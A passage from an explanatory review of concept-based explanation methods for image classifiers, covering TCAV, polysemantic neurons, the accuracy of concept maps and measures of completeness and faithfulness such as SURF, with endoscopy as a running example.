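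This mixing affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues consider the "red" score misleading because the network probably didn't use colour, given that it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

That argument is weaker than it looks. If every red shape is a triangle, red is good evidence that a shape is a triangle, and a network could give it some weight without ever making a mistake on images of this kind. Testing the network on red striped squares would show whether it does.

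### Opposite signs with similar directions

Nicolson and colleagues also tested CAVs on a melanoma classifier, using clinical signs that experts had labelled. With random skin images as the contrast set, the CAVs for these signs were right only 50–65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the contrast set was instead made up of images without the sign.

The resulting TCAV scores looked convincing because irregular versions of the signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many signs agreed across layers.

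But the CAVs made little sense. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" should be unlike the one for "irregular vascular structures", yet that was the only CAV to which it had a positive similarity (0.11). Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because both CAVs had the same contrast set, images without such structures, so each may partly mean "blood vessels are visible". CAVs made with random contrast images did not show this pattern, but they were barely better than guessing. The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

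The scores agreed with medical knowledge, so they could have been mistaken for a success. A relative CAV, trained to distinguish regular from irregular vessels, might work better because both sets of images would show vessels.

A learned concept can also include its position in the image. In the same study, the CAV for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate, which suggests that the original examples were unbalanced.

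### Different answers from different layers

A concept's TCAV scores can contradict each other across layers even when its CAV is accurate in every layer. In one of the networks trained on artificial shapes, the scores indicated that "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer.

One reason is that a step along a CAV in one layer usually doesn't correspond to any fixed step in a later layer. Suppose we add 1 to a channel that feeds into a ReLU. The output rises from 2 to 3 if the channel's value was 2, but stays at zero if it was −2, so no single step after the ReLU can match both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match for every image requires the layers in between to be linear, apart from an unlikely special case. They also suggest that different layers represent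 different aspects of a concept.

To find out how often layers disagree, they calculate

$$S_{\text{consistent}} = \left|\,2(p - 0.5)\,\right|$$

where $p$ is the fraction of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. They count only scores that pass the significance test. If all the layers agree, the result is 1. If three out of four agree, it is 0.5, and an even split gives 0.

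The average was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photos. Even splits were rare (5.5% and 2.1% of cases), but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less. A test on one layer will therefore usually give the same sign as tests on the others, but not reliably enough for a medical audit. In the melanoma classifier, "ruler" counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another, and the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

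### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, as the earlier example of instruments and bright light showed. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues examine this problem and propose a remedy in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022).

In that example, an instrument adds (1, 0) to two channels and bright light adds (1, 1). Four frames cover all the combinations:

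| Frame | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, dim light | 1 | 0 |
| Instrument, bright light | 2 | 1 |
| No instrument, dim light | 0 | 0 |
| No instrument, bright light | 1 | 1 |

A linear classifier will learn weights close to (1, −1), which give 1 for both frames with an instrument and 0 for the others. The −1 only cancels the light. Pahde and colleagues call anything unrelated to the concept, such as the light, a distractor.

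The classifier's direction also depends on the channels' units. If we multiply the first channel by 1,000, the classifier can separate the frames with weights of (0.001, −1). Its direction then lies almost entirely along the second channel, even though an instrument still changes only the first.

The remedy is to reverse the question. A linear classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation from the label, which gives what they call a pattern-based CAV:

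$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[A, t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

In this formula, $A$ stands for the activations, $t$ is the concept label (1 or −1) and $\sigma_t^2$ is the label's variance. With yes-or-no labels, $h$ points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the table, the averages are (1.5, 0.5) with an instrument and (0.5, 0.5) without, so the difference is (1, 0), which equals the effect of an instrument. Many newer methods build their CAVs this way.

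Pahde and colleagues tested the remedy using concepts they could control. They added timestamps to skin images, brightened x-rays of hands and changed the body parts of computer-generated birds, then measured how the model's activations changed between each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and for all three kinds of image, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to this change than those from a linear classifier.

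The linear classifiers were still better at telling the two groups of images apart. This is a problem for TCAV users, who usually check a CAV's quality by its accuracy on new examples, because here the less faithful direction scored higher.

Pattern-based CAVs don't solve the problem of concepts that occur together. If every frame with an instrument is bright and every other frame is dim, the average activations for the two groups are (2, 1) and (0, 0). Their difference, (2, 1), is the effect of the instrument plus the effect of the light, and no formula can separate the two effects using those frames alone.

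### Channels with several meanings

CRP avoids example images by following single channels, but a channel may respond to several unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in the photo classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) used this one to explain why neurons make poor units for human understanding. (A neuron in a language model is a single unit with much the same role as a channel.) The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, superposition, is that a network has more concepts than neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still took this view.

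*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers have misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as two separate "poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures are rough and depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

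On this account, many neurons that seem to detect several things first detected one and then expanded to others. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to a report by newsroomamerica.com (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. Critics cited in the same article include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

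In related work published by Anthropic in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons in language models fire and what they add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different cases, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

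One neuron, for example, adds the word "John" in two different contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", so a name based on its inputs would miss what it does. For image classifiers, relevance maximisation should reduce the risk of such misnaming, because it picks images in which a channel mattered to the prediction.

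A more detailed study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports a middle position. It found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either one function or one that clearly dominates, but that some are polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. The Gemma 3 models among them needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with about 8% in the Goodfire study. That doesn't make the neurons less meaningful, but it means people have many more of them to name.

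### How far this applies to image classifiers

Most of these numbers come from language models, so they are weak evidence about a network that looks for polyps. Cammarata's essay does cover image classifiers, but the results depend heavily on the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99–100% were. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

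This is encouraging for people who use CRP on modern classifiers, but less so for VGG-16, which is as old as Inception v1 and was used in many of the CRP experiments. Medical classifiers need their own audit because they usually see a narrow range of images and choose between only a few classes.

Even a channel that detects only one kind of feature can have the wrong name. The VGG-16 channel that helped to expose watermarks seems to detect only thin pale strokes, such as whiskers, so "watermark" would be a bad name for it. A channel named "polyp" could likewise detect only round bumps, whether or not they are polyps.

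### Naming a concept from a few pictures

People usually name a discovered concept, or a channel, by looking at the few images that activate it most and deciding what they have in common. These images can be unrepresentative. Suppose a channel is active in 150 frames, of which 90 show polyps and 60 show bubbles, and the ten that activate it most all show polyps. Anyone who looks at those ten will name the channel "polyp", which is wrong for 40% of the frames in which it is active.

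In the ACE study, typically only a little over half of the participants gave a concept the same name or a synonym, and there is little other direct evidence on how often people agree. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since people looking at the same ten frames can all make the same mistake.

People have trouble recognizing concepts even when they are given the names. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 people to mark which concepts from a list were present in photos of everyday places. People found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had eight, and 56.8% when it had 32. If people miss this many familiar objects, they will probably also struggle to judge whether a name fits a channel.

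Software can assign names instead. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares the area where a channel is active with the areas that people have labelled in a photo collection, and picks the label whose areas overlap most. Doumanoglou and colleagues use it as a best effort to name the directions they discovered. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of 123 channels got very different labels when the photo collection was ADE20k than when it was Pascal. One channel was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

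Polysemantic channels explain few of these conflicts. The paper's appendix reports 69 conflicts, but only seven channels responded strongly to both concepts. A better explanation may be that even the best available label often fits a channel poorly. For the "pool table" channel, the overlap was only 7% of the combined area, and the method accepts any label with an overlap above 4%.

### Testing whether a name fits

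The easiest checks need no new images. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs at several layers and comparing the CAVs of related concepts, which is how they noticed the problem with regular and irregular vessels. A user who has a second source of examples can also repeat the analysis with it to see whether the results hold.

Ramaswamy and colleagues add a stricter rule, that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In one method they tested, the top five concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to detect than bathrooms. They doubt that a network would recognise a room through objects it can barely detect. This rule seems too strict, because several weak signs can be more reliable together than any one of them alone. If five independent signs are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the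 time.

Held-out examples are a better test, provided they include cases that separate the concept from features that usually appear with it. Suppose instruments appear in 90 of 100 frames with polyps and in 10 of 100 frames without. A direction that detects only instruments would be 90% accurate as a "polyp" detector, but wrong on every frame that shows a polyp without instruments. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for frames with both, with neither and with only one of the two. The test should also include bubbles, folds and reflections.

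Another approach is to test how well the name alone predicts when the concept activates. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model their written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. They also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a "polyp" channel, a doctor who hasn't seen the top images could predict which new frames, including some near misses, will activate it.

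Controlled edits give the strongest evidence because they change one thing at a time. Adding a polyp to a frame should raise the "polyp" value, and changing the light or adding an instrument should not affect it, as in the thought experiment with knobs by Marconato and colleagues. Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest using generated images with and without a concept. Adding or removing a timestamp is easy, but doing the same with a clinical sign is much harder, as the blood-vessel edits in the melanoma study by Rahman and colleagues showed. Frames from before and after a doctor removes a polyp would avoid artificial edits, but the removal leaves a wound that the classifier might react to.

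## Whether a concept map shows where the concept is

A correctly named concept can still have a misleading map. If the "polyp" map for an endoscopy frame has a red patch over a fold in the bowel wall, a doctor can't tell from the map whether the network mistook the fold for a polyp or the patch is in the wrong place.

### How a map goes wrong

Most concept maps come from a deep layer with a coarse grid. *CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes a sharper kind of heatmap, says such grids are about a thousandth the size of the image. A ResNet152, for example, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The enlarged map looks smooth because software blends neighbouring cells, but it can't show the outline of a polyp 20 pixels wide.

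Each cell also depends on far more of the image than the square it covers. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a cell drawn over 16 by 16 pixels depends on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels, nearly the full width of the image. A bright cell over the background can therefore be a response to something well outside it. CRP avoids enlarging a coarse grid by tracing relevance down to the pixels, and CRAFT can avoid it by using pixel gradients, but most maps in this section come from coarse grids.

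Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that don't affect the classifier's output, because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 in both the top and bottom halves of an image, but the later layers use only the top half. If the gradient is 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, the channel's weight is the average, 0.5. Multiplying this weight by the activation gives a value of 1 everywhere, including the bottom half.

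Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that heatmaps can highlight parts of an image that a trained classifier cannot use. They built a VGG-style photo classifier whose output could not depend on the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. The right class was still among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time. They then tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted areas in the hidden part.

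This error can occur in networks like VGG-16, whose later layers treat each position differently, but it can't occur at the last layer of the endoscopy ResNet152, which averages each channel before the weighted sum and so gives every position the same weight.

### Two standards for a good map

Calling a concept map accurate can mean either that it matches the outline a person would draw around the concept or that it marks the pixels the model's concept value depends on.

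Suppose every boat in a network's training photos was on water, and the network computes its "boat" value entirely from the water. In a photo divided into 100 cells, the boat fills 20 and the water 40. A faithful map marks the 40 water cells and none of the boat cells. A method that tends to mark whatever object stands out marks 18 of the boat cells and 4 others.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Compared with the boat's outline, the faithful map scores 0 and the other map scores 18/24 = 0.75. The map that is wrong about the network scores much higher, and it hides that the network isn't responding to boats. The frisbee detector that relied on dogs is a real example.

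A faithful map can score badly even when the network uses sensible evidence. If a patch of striped flank is enough for the network to recognise a zebra, the map should mark only the flank.

Overlap with an outline therefore tests the map and the network together. To check whether the map matches the network, researchers have to change the image. In this example, blanking the water would lower the "boat" value, while blanking the boat would leave it unchanged.

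### Overlap with human outlines

Raw IoU is hard to interpret because a heatmap has no edge. One solution is to keep the brightest 1% of pixels, then the brightest 2%, and so on, and measure the area under the resulting curve of IoU values. But large objects raise this number even when the pixels are chosen at random. A random half of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.33 with an outline that fills half the image, while a random 5% has an IoU of only about 0.03 with an outline that fills 5%.

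*CE-FAM* corrects for this with a normalised score:

$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{high}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}}}$$

AUC is the area under the map's curve, $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}}$ is the area for a random map and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{high}}$ is the area for a perfect one. A random map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. The paper counts a concept as a hit if its map scores above 0.5.

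The main test used Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with outlines for objects, parts, colours and materials. The test compared CE-FAM, which combines many channels for each concept, with two methods that match a concept to single channels. Each method produced several maps per concept. The table shows the results for a ResNet50, first for the best of each method's top four maps and then for its top-ranked map.

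| Method | NRA, best of four | Hits, best of four | NRA, first choice | Hits, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.361 | 24.7% | 0.239 | 14.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.334 | 19.9% | 0.220 | 10.5% |
| WWW | 0.278 | 11.4% | 0.180 | 4.8% |

The first-choice results matter more in practice, because picking the best of four maps requires already knowing the outline that the map is supposed to find. CE-FAM did better than the other two methods, but only about one in seven of its first choices was a hit. Its maps were much better for whole objects: 74.4% were hits on ImageNet-S, a set of photos with outlines of the labelled object.

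CE-FAM's maps also come from an added branch, which takes the classifier's channels as input and is trained to imitate a vision-language model. The maps show where this branch detects a concept, but the classifier itself might not use that concept.

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx only on whole objects, by adding up the maps for all of a class's concepts and comparing the total with the object's outline. For a ResNet50, the mean IoU was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the next best method and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. These scores don't show that the "beak" map covers the beak. ConEx also discards concepts that cover too little of the object, which probably helps its total match the outline. Elisha and colleagues say that good overlap does not guarantee a good explanation.

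They also ran a test closer to the second standard, using computer-generated birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail can be removed one at a time. The benchmark ranks the parts twice, by how much of the map's total falls on each and by how far the class logit drops when each is removed, then scores how well the rankings agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. ConEx scored highest, at 0.64, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28, so a method can match outlines well and still be a weak guide to which parts matter.

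### Existence and location in bird photos

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested individual concepts in post-hoc CBMs. These models convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck by measuring its activations along a set of CAVs and fitting a weighted sum to the results. Their network classified the same 200 bird species, with the same 112 concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' study.

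An existence metric measures whether the concepts that contributed most to a prediction are present in the image, according to the dataset's labels. The top concept was present in 55.4% of correctly classified images. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

Some of these cases may not be errors. A concept's weight and value can both be negative, so the absence of a white throat can correctly count as evidence for a black-throated bird. The explanation should then read "no white throat", which a map could not locate.

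A global metric uses cosine similarity to compare each concept's weights across the 200 species with the human labels. For "black eyes" the similarity was −0.63. This value is also hard to interpret, because giving a high weight to a feature that many species share does little to help a classifier tell them apart.

The location metric, the most informative of the three, measures whether the brightest part of a concept's map contains the central point of the right body part. The table shows the results for the top concept.

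| Area of the map counted as bright | Contains the right point | Expected for a random area |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

These maps are barely better than chance at locating concepts. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photo, so a map that always marked the middle would probably do at least as well. The "grey leg" map for a nuthatch covered the whole body, and a "blue crown" map marked the area around a leg.

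### Bottleneck models that look elsewhere

Concept maps can also miss the concept in an ordinary CBM, which learns its concepts from labels. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for the concepts of CBMs trained on the bird photos. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three heatmap methods, even though the CBMs had predicted the concept correctly in these images. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar maps, and that a CBM could predict something about a body part that was not visible.

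Both studies rely on heatmaps, which could themselves be at fault, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by editing the images. They blacked out the body part that a concept refers to and measured the change in the concept's value, then did the same with an unrelated part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for the unrelated one. With the tail blacked out, a CBM could still predict the tail's colour, presumably from the rest of the bird.

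For a CBM that gets its concepts from a vision-language model, the two changes were 0.053 and 0.052. The gap between them was wider for objects in everyday scenes, where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. Filling the masked areas with an average colour instead of black confirmed the results.

Raman and colleagues also trained CBMs on simple images in which no shape gave any clue about the others. A seven-layer CBM passed the masking test, with changes of 0.500 and 0.052. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a shape's region, they could completely reverse the concept's value. Deeper networks were more vulnerable to such changes. Images altered this way would rarely occur in a clinic, so the masking results are more worrying for a medical classifier.

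The main cause is probably the training data. If 95% of birds with a grey back also have a grey tail, a network that predicts the tail's colour from the back will be right for 95% of those birds, and training does little to make it use the tail itself. The bird dataset makes this worse by giving every photo of a species the same concept labels, even when the tail is out of the frame. A network can therefore predict all the labels by recognising the species.

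### Better labels and better training

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this explanation with pictures of three playing cards. Each of the 52 cards was a concept, the labels were always correct, and the cards appeared in many combinations. For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive LRP relevance fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30–40%, close to the one-third expected by chance.

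When CBMs were trained on just six fixed hands, most of their maps no longer marked the right card. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so a network could not learn from the data which was which.

Locating concepts was harder in chest x-rays, where Furby and colleagues compared the maps for signs such as an enlarged heart with radiologists' outlines. Even for the best-matching concept, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of the x-ray the outlines cover. The training labels were also unreliable, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers had counted uncertain findings as present.

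In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to estimate which patches of an image fit each concept's phrase, and add a training term that rewards their concept bottleneck model (CBM) for computing the concept's value from those patches. In bird photos, the brightest area of the concept's Grad-CAM map contained the right body part 72.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an earlier label-free CBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM, which learns from automatically drawn boxes.

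That comparison favours the new model, because the training term shapes almost the same quantity that Grad-CAM displays. A deletion test is more independent of that term. Jeon and colleagues blanked the box around each concept and measured how much of the concept's score remained.

| Images | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| Animals | 94% | 99% | 88% |
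| Skin disease | 81% | 89% | 66% |

These scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 marks the boundary between "absent" and "present", so a remaining score of 66% is lower than it sounds. The averages for skin disease imply a fall from about 0.80 to 0.52, so blanking the lesion removed nearly all the evidence that the concept was present. For birds, the score fell only from about 0.85 to 0.68. Location-aware training seems to help, but the model still gets much of its evidence about a bird's parts from elsewhere.

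### Vision transformers

A vision transformer repeatedly mixes information between image patches, which are often 16 by 16 pixels. After a few layers, the numbers stored for a patch over a bird's beak can include information from anywhere in the image. Small features may also be split across several patches. Elisha and colleagues consider concept maps for transformers an unsolved problem, and ConEx doesn't produce them.

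*CE-FAM* produces concept maps for a transformer, and by the overlap standard they are better than its maps for a ResNet50. With first-choice maps, 19.3% of concepts in Broden and 78.3% of whole objects in ImageNet-S were hits. The methods that use single channels almost always failed on the transformer.

These results show only that the patches over a beak contain information about beaks, not that the concept map shows where the concept is. That information may have come from other patches, and an overlap score can't detect this.

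### Concepts that have no place

Some concepts describe the whole image, such as blur or bad lighting in an endoscopy frame, or the size of a bird. Researchers usually leave such concepts out of their tests. Aysel and colleagues dropped 23 of the 112 bird concepts because they didn't belong to a body part, and *CE-FAM* left out scenes and textures because Broden has no outlines for them. Raman and colleagues treat the whole image as the region for such concepts, so every model passes their test.

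Software will draw a map for "poor image quality" even though the concept applies to the whole frame, and some cells will be brighter than others. A doctor could easily mistake a bright spot for a finding. Reporting the concept's value without a map, and checking that value by blurring or darkening the whole frame, would be safer.

### What would make a map trustworthy

To test a "polyp" map, researchers could replace the marked area with normal bowel lining and measure the change in the "polyp" value, then do the same to an unmarked area of equal size. A realistic replacement is better than a black rectangle, which might change the value just because it looks strange. If only the first edit lowers the value, the map marks something the network uses.

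The value might also stay high after the first edit because the network has a second source of evidence, as with a boat detector that responds to either a hull or water. Researchers should therefore also keep the marked area and replace everything else. If the value stays high, the marked area is enough by itself to produce it.

Doctors' outlines of the polyp become useful after these edits. If the edits support the map but the map misses the polyp, the map is probably right about the network, and the network is relying on something other than the polyp. If the map matches the outline but the edits have no effect, the map shows where the polyp is but doesn't explain the network's "polyp" value.

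## Whether the listed concepts account for the prediction

An explanation can name and locate each of its concepts correctly but still leave out most of what led to a prediction. Suppose an endoscopy classifier gives a frame an "abnormal" logit of 10, and the explanation lists "polyp" with a contribution of 1 and "redness" with 0.5. Both numbers may be right, but the other 8.5 came from something the explanation doesn't show the doctor, such as an instrument in the frame.

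### Completeness

Completeness measures how much of a classifier's behaviour a set of concepts can recover. Written as a formula, the score that Yeh and colleagues define is

$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \mathrm{acc}\big[h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{\mathrm{acc}\big[f(x)\big] - a_r}$$

Here $v(x)$ holds the concept scores for an image $x$, $g$ is the small network that turns them back into activations, $h$ is the rest of the classifier, and $f$ is the whole classifier. The term acc means accuracy, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. If accuracy is 90% for the whole classifier, 80% with the concepts alone and 50% for guessing, the completeness is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.75$.

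Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to account for the prediction. Their example is a classifier that answers "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is equally likely to be present or absent. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can do no better than guess, so the completeness of that set is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1.

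They also tested a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Four concepts, two for each kind of review, had a completeness of 0.97. Adding five snippets typical of the most negative concept to each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the classifier does respond to that concept.

The method scores each of the four concepts separately for every stretch of ten words, so a review with 40 stretches gives 160 scores. The network $g$, which has 500 hidden units, then combines them in a way that the explanation doesn't show. A completeness of 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that a reader could work out the prediction from four numbers.

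The score also compares overall accuracy, not individual predictions. If the classifier and its reconstruction each misclassify ten of 100 images, the completeness is 1, even if those are different images and the two disagree on 20 of them.

Vielhaben and colleagues avoid the extra network by measuring how much of a class's weights the concepts cover in the last layer:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

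where $w$ is the list of weights and $w^{\perp}$ is the part that lies outside all the concepts. With weights of 3 and 4 and a single concept that covers the first channel, the completeness is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. But this is a share of the weights, not of any particular output. In an image with activations of 2 and 0.1, the concept contributes 6 of the 6.4 units, or 94%.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance and records how quickly the class's logit or the classifier's accuracy falls. Researchers take a steep fall as a sign that the explanation is faithful. To remove a concept, ACE paints over its pixels in grey, MCD fills them in from the surrounding image, and CRAFT sets the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilds the activations.

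Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that these tests are unreliable, partly because it is unclear what removing a concept means. Setting "redness" to zero might leave some redness behind, or also remove part of "polyp" if the two directions overlap. The altered input may also be unlike anything the model has seen, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such unusual inputs to hide its reliance on features it should not have used.

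The second objection is strong for grey patches and for deletions in early layers. It matters much less at the last layer before the logits, where the remaining calculation is a weighted sum, so removing a concept only subtracts its contribution. Realistic edits to an image also largely avoid the problem.

A more basic limitation is that deletion tests check the order of the concepts but not whether the list is long enough. In the endoscopy example, removing "polyp" and then "redness" lowers the logit as fast as possible with that list, but the logit is still 8.5 after both are removed. Vielhaben and colleagues add that a method can get the steepest fall by treating the whole object as one concept, which explains very little.

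Deletion tests are still common, though some newer papers add controls. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of removing important concepts with that of removing random ones, which helps to separate the loss of a particular concept from the damage that any removal causes.

The reverse test keeps the top concepts and removes the rest. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a bird classifier was right 76.46% of the time with all its concepts and equally often with only the top five for each image. This is a better test of sufficiency, but it is probably easy to pass. If the five concepts kept are those that most raised the predicted class's score, that class will usually still score highest.

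### Adding up the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja suggest a stricter test. If an explanation lists concepts and their importances, a reader should be able to multiply each concept's value by its importance, add up the results and get the model's output. For class $i$ the sum is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the value of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. This formula is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the part of the model that the explanation covers. It has no parameters to train, so it can't make up for a poor explanation. At the last layer, the model's own calculation has the same form, apart from a constant.

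The test, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), compares these sums with the model's logits for every class. One measure is the average absolute difference between the logits. The other converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the surrogate's. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability the surrogate puts on the wrong classes.

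Suppose the model's logits are 6 for "abnormal" and 2 for "normal", and the explanation's sums are 7 and 1. The average logit error is 1. The probability of "abnormal" is 98.2% according to the model and 99.8% according to the explanation, so the probability error is only 0.016. Conversely, with 101 classes, an error of 10 in the predicted class's logit adds only 0.1 to the average logit error but can completely change the probabilities.

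### A check with random explanations

The true faithfulness of most explanations is unknown, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations that they could rank by faithfulness in advance. The first, a perfect explanation, used the model's own last-layer weights, with one concept per class. The second kept those concepts but gave them random importances. The third used random concepts and random importances. A good measure of faithfulness should score each explanation worse than the one before it.

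They compared SURF with the measures from the papers that introduced ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both measures rebuild the activations from the concepts and then run the last layer, without using the importances. The model was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in Caltech-101, a standard set of photos. The table gives the probability error for each explanation, averaged over ten runs.

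| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure could not show that the importances were meaningless. ConceptSHAP's measure gave the random explanation a far higher score than the perfect one. It relies on a trained network with about a million parameters, which can apparently predict well even from random concepts. The perfect explanation seems to have scored poorly because the network's training failed, since its concepts contain everything needed to compute the logits.

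The check is a good reason to distrust both older measures, but it somewhat favours SURF, because the perfect explanation is exactly what SURF's formula computes. Kumar and Ahuja did not apply the check to deletion tests.

Matching the model's top class is weak evidence that the listed concepts account for the prediction. Even with random importances, the SURF sums gave the same top class as the model 97.5% of the time.

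### How seven methods did

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven ways of discovering concepts on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only method not yet described, finds directions with a technique closely related to PCA and ranks them using gradients. The last row repeats the result for the random explanation.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
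|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. Even the sparse autoencoder misplaced almost a fifth of the probability on average.

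An explanation can choose the same top class as the model but give it a very different probability, which is how ICE could match the model's top class 98.9% of the time with a probability error of 0.628. For example, the model might give "chair" a probability of 90% and each of the other 100 classes 0.1%, while the explanation's sums give "chair" 27% and each of the others 0.73%. Both choose "chair", but the probability error is 0.63. If the sums gave "chair" only 2%, the error would be 0.88, about the same as CRAFT's, and "chair" would still come first.

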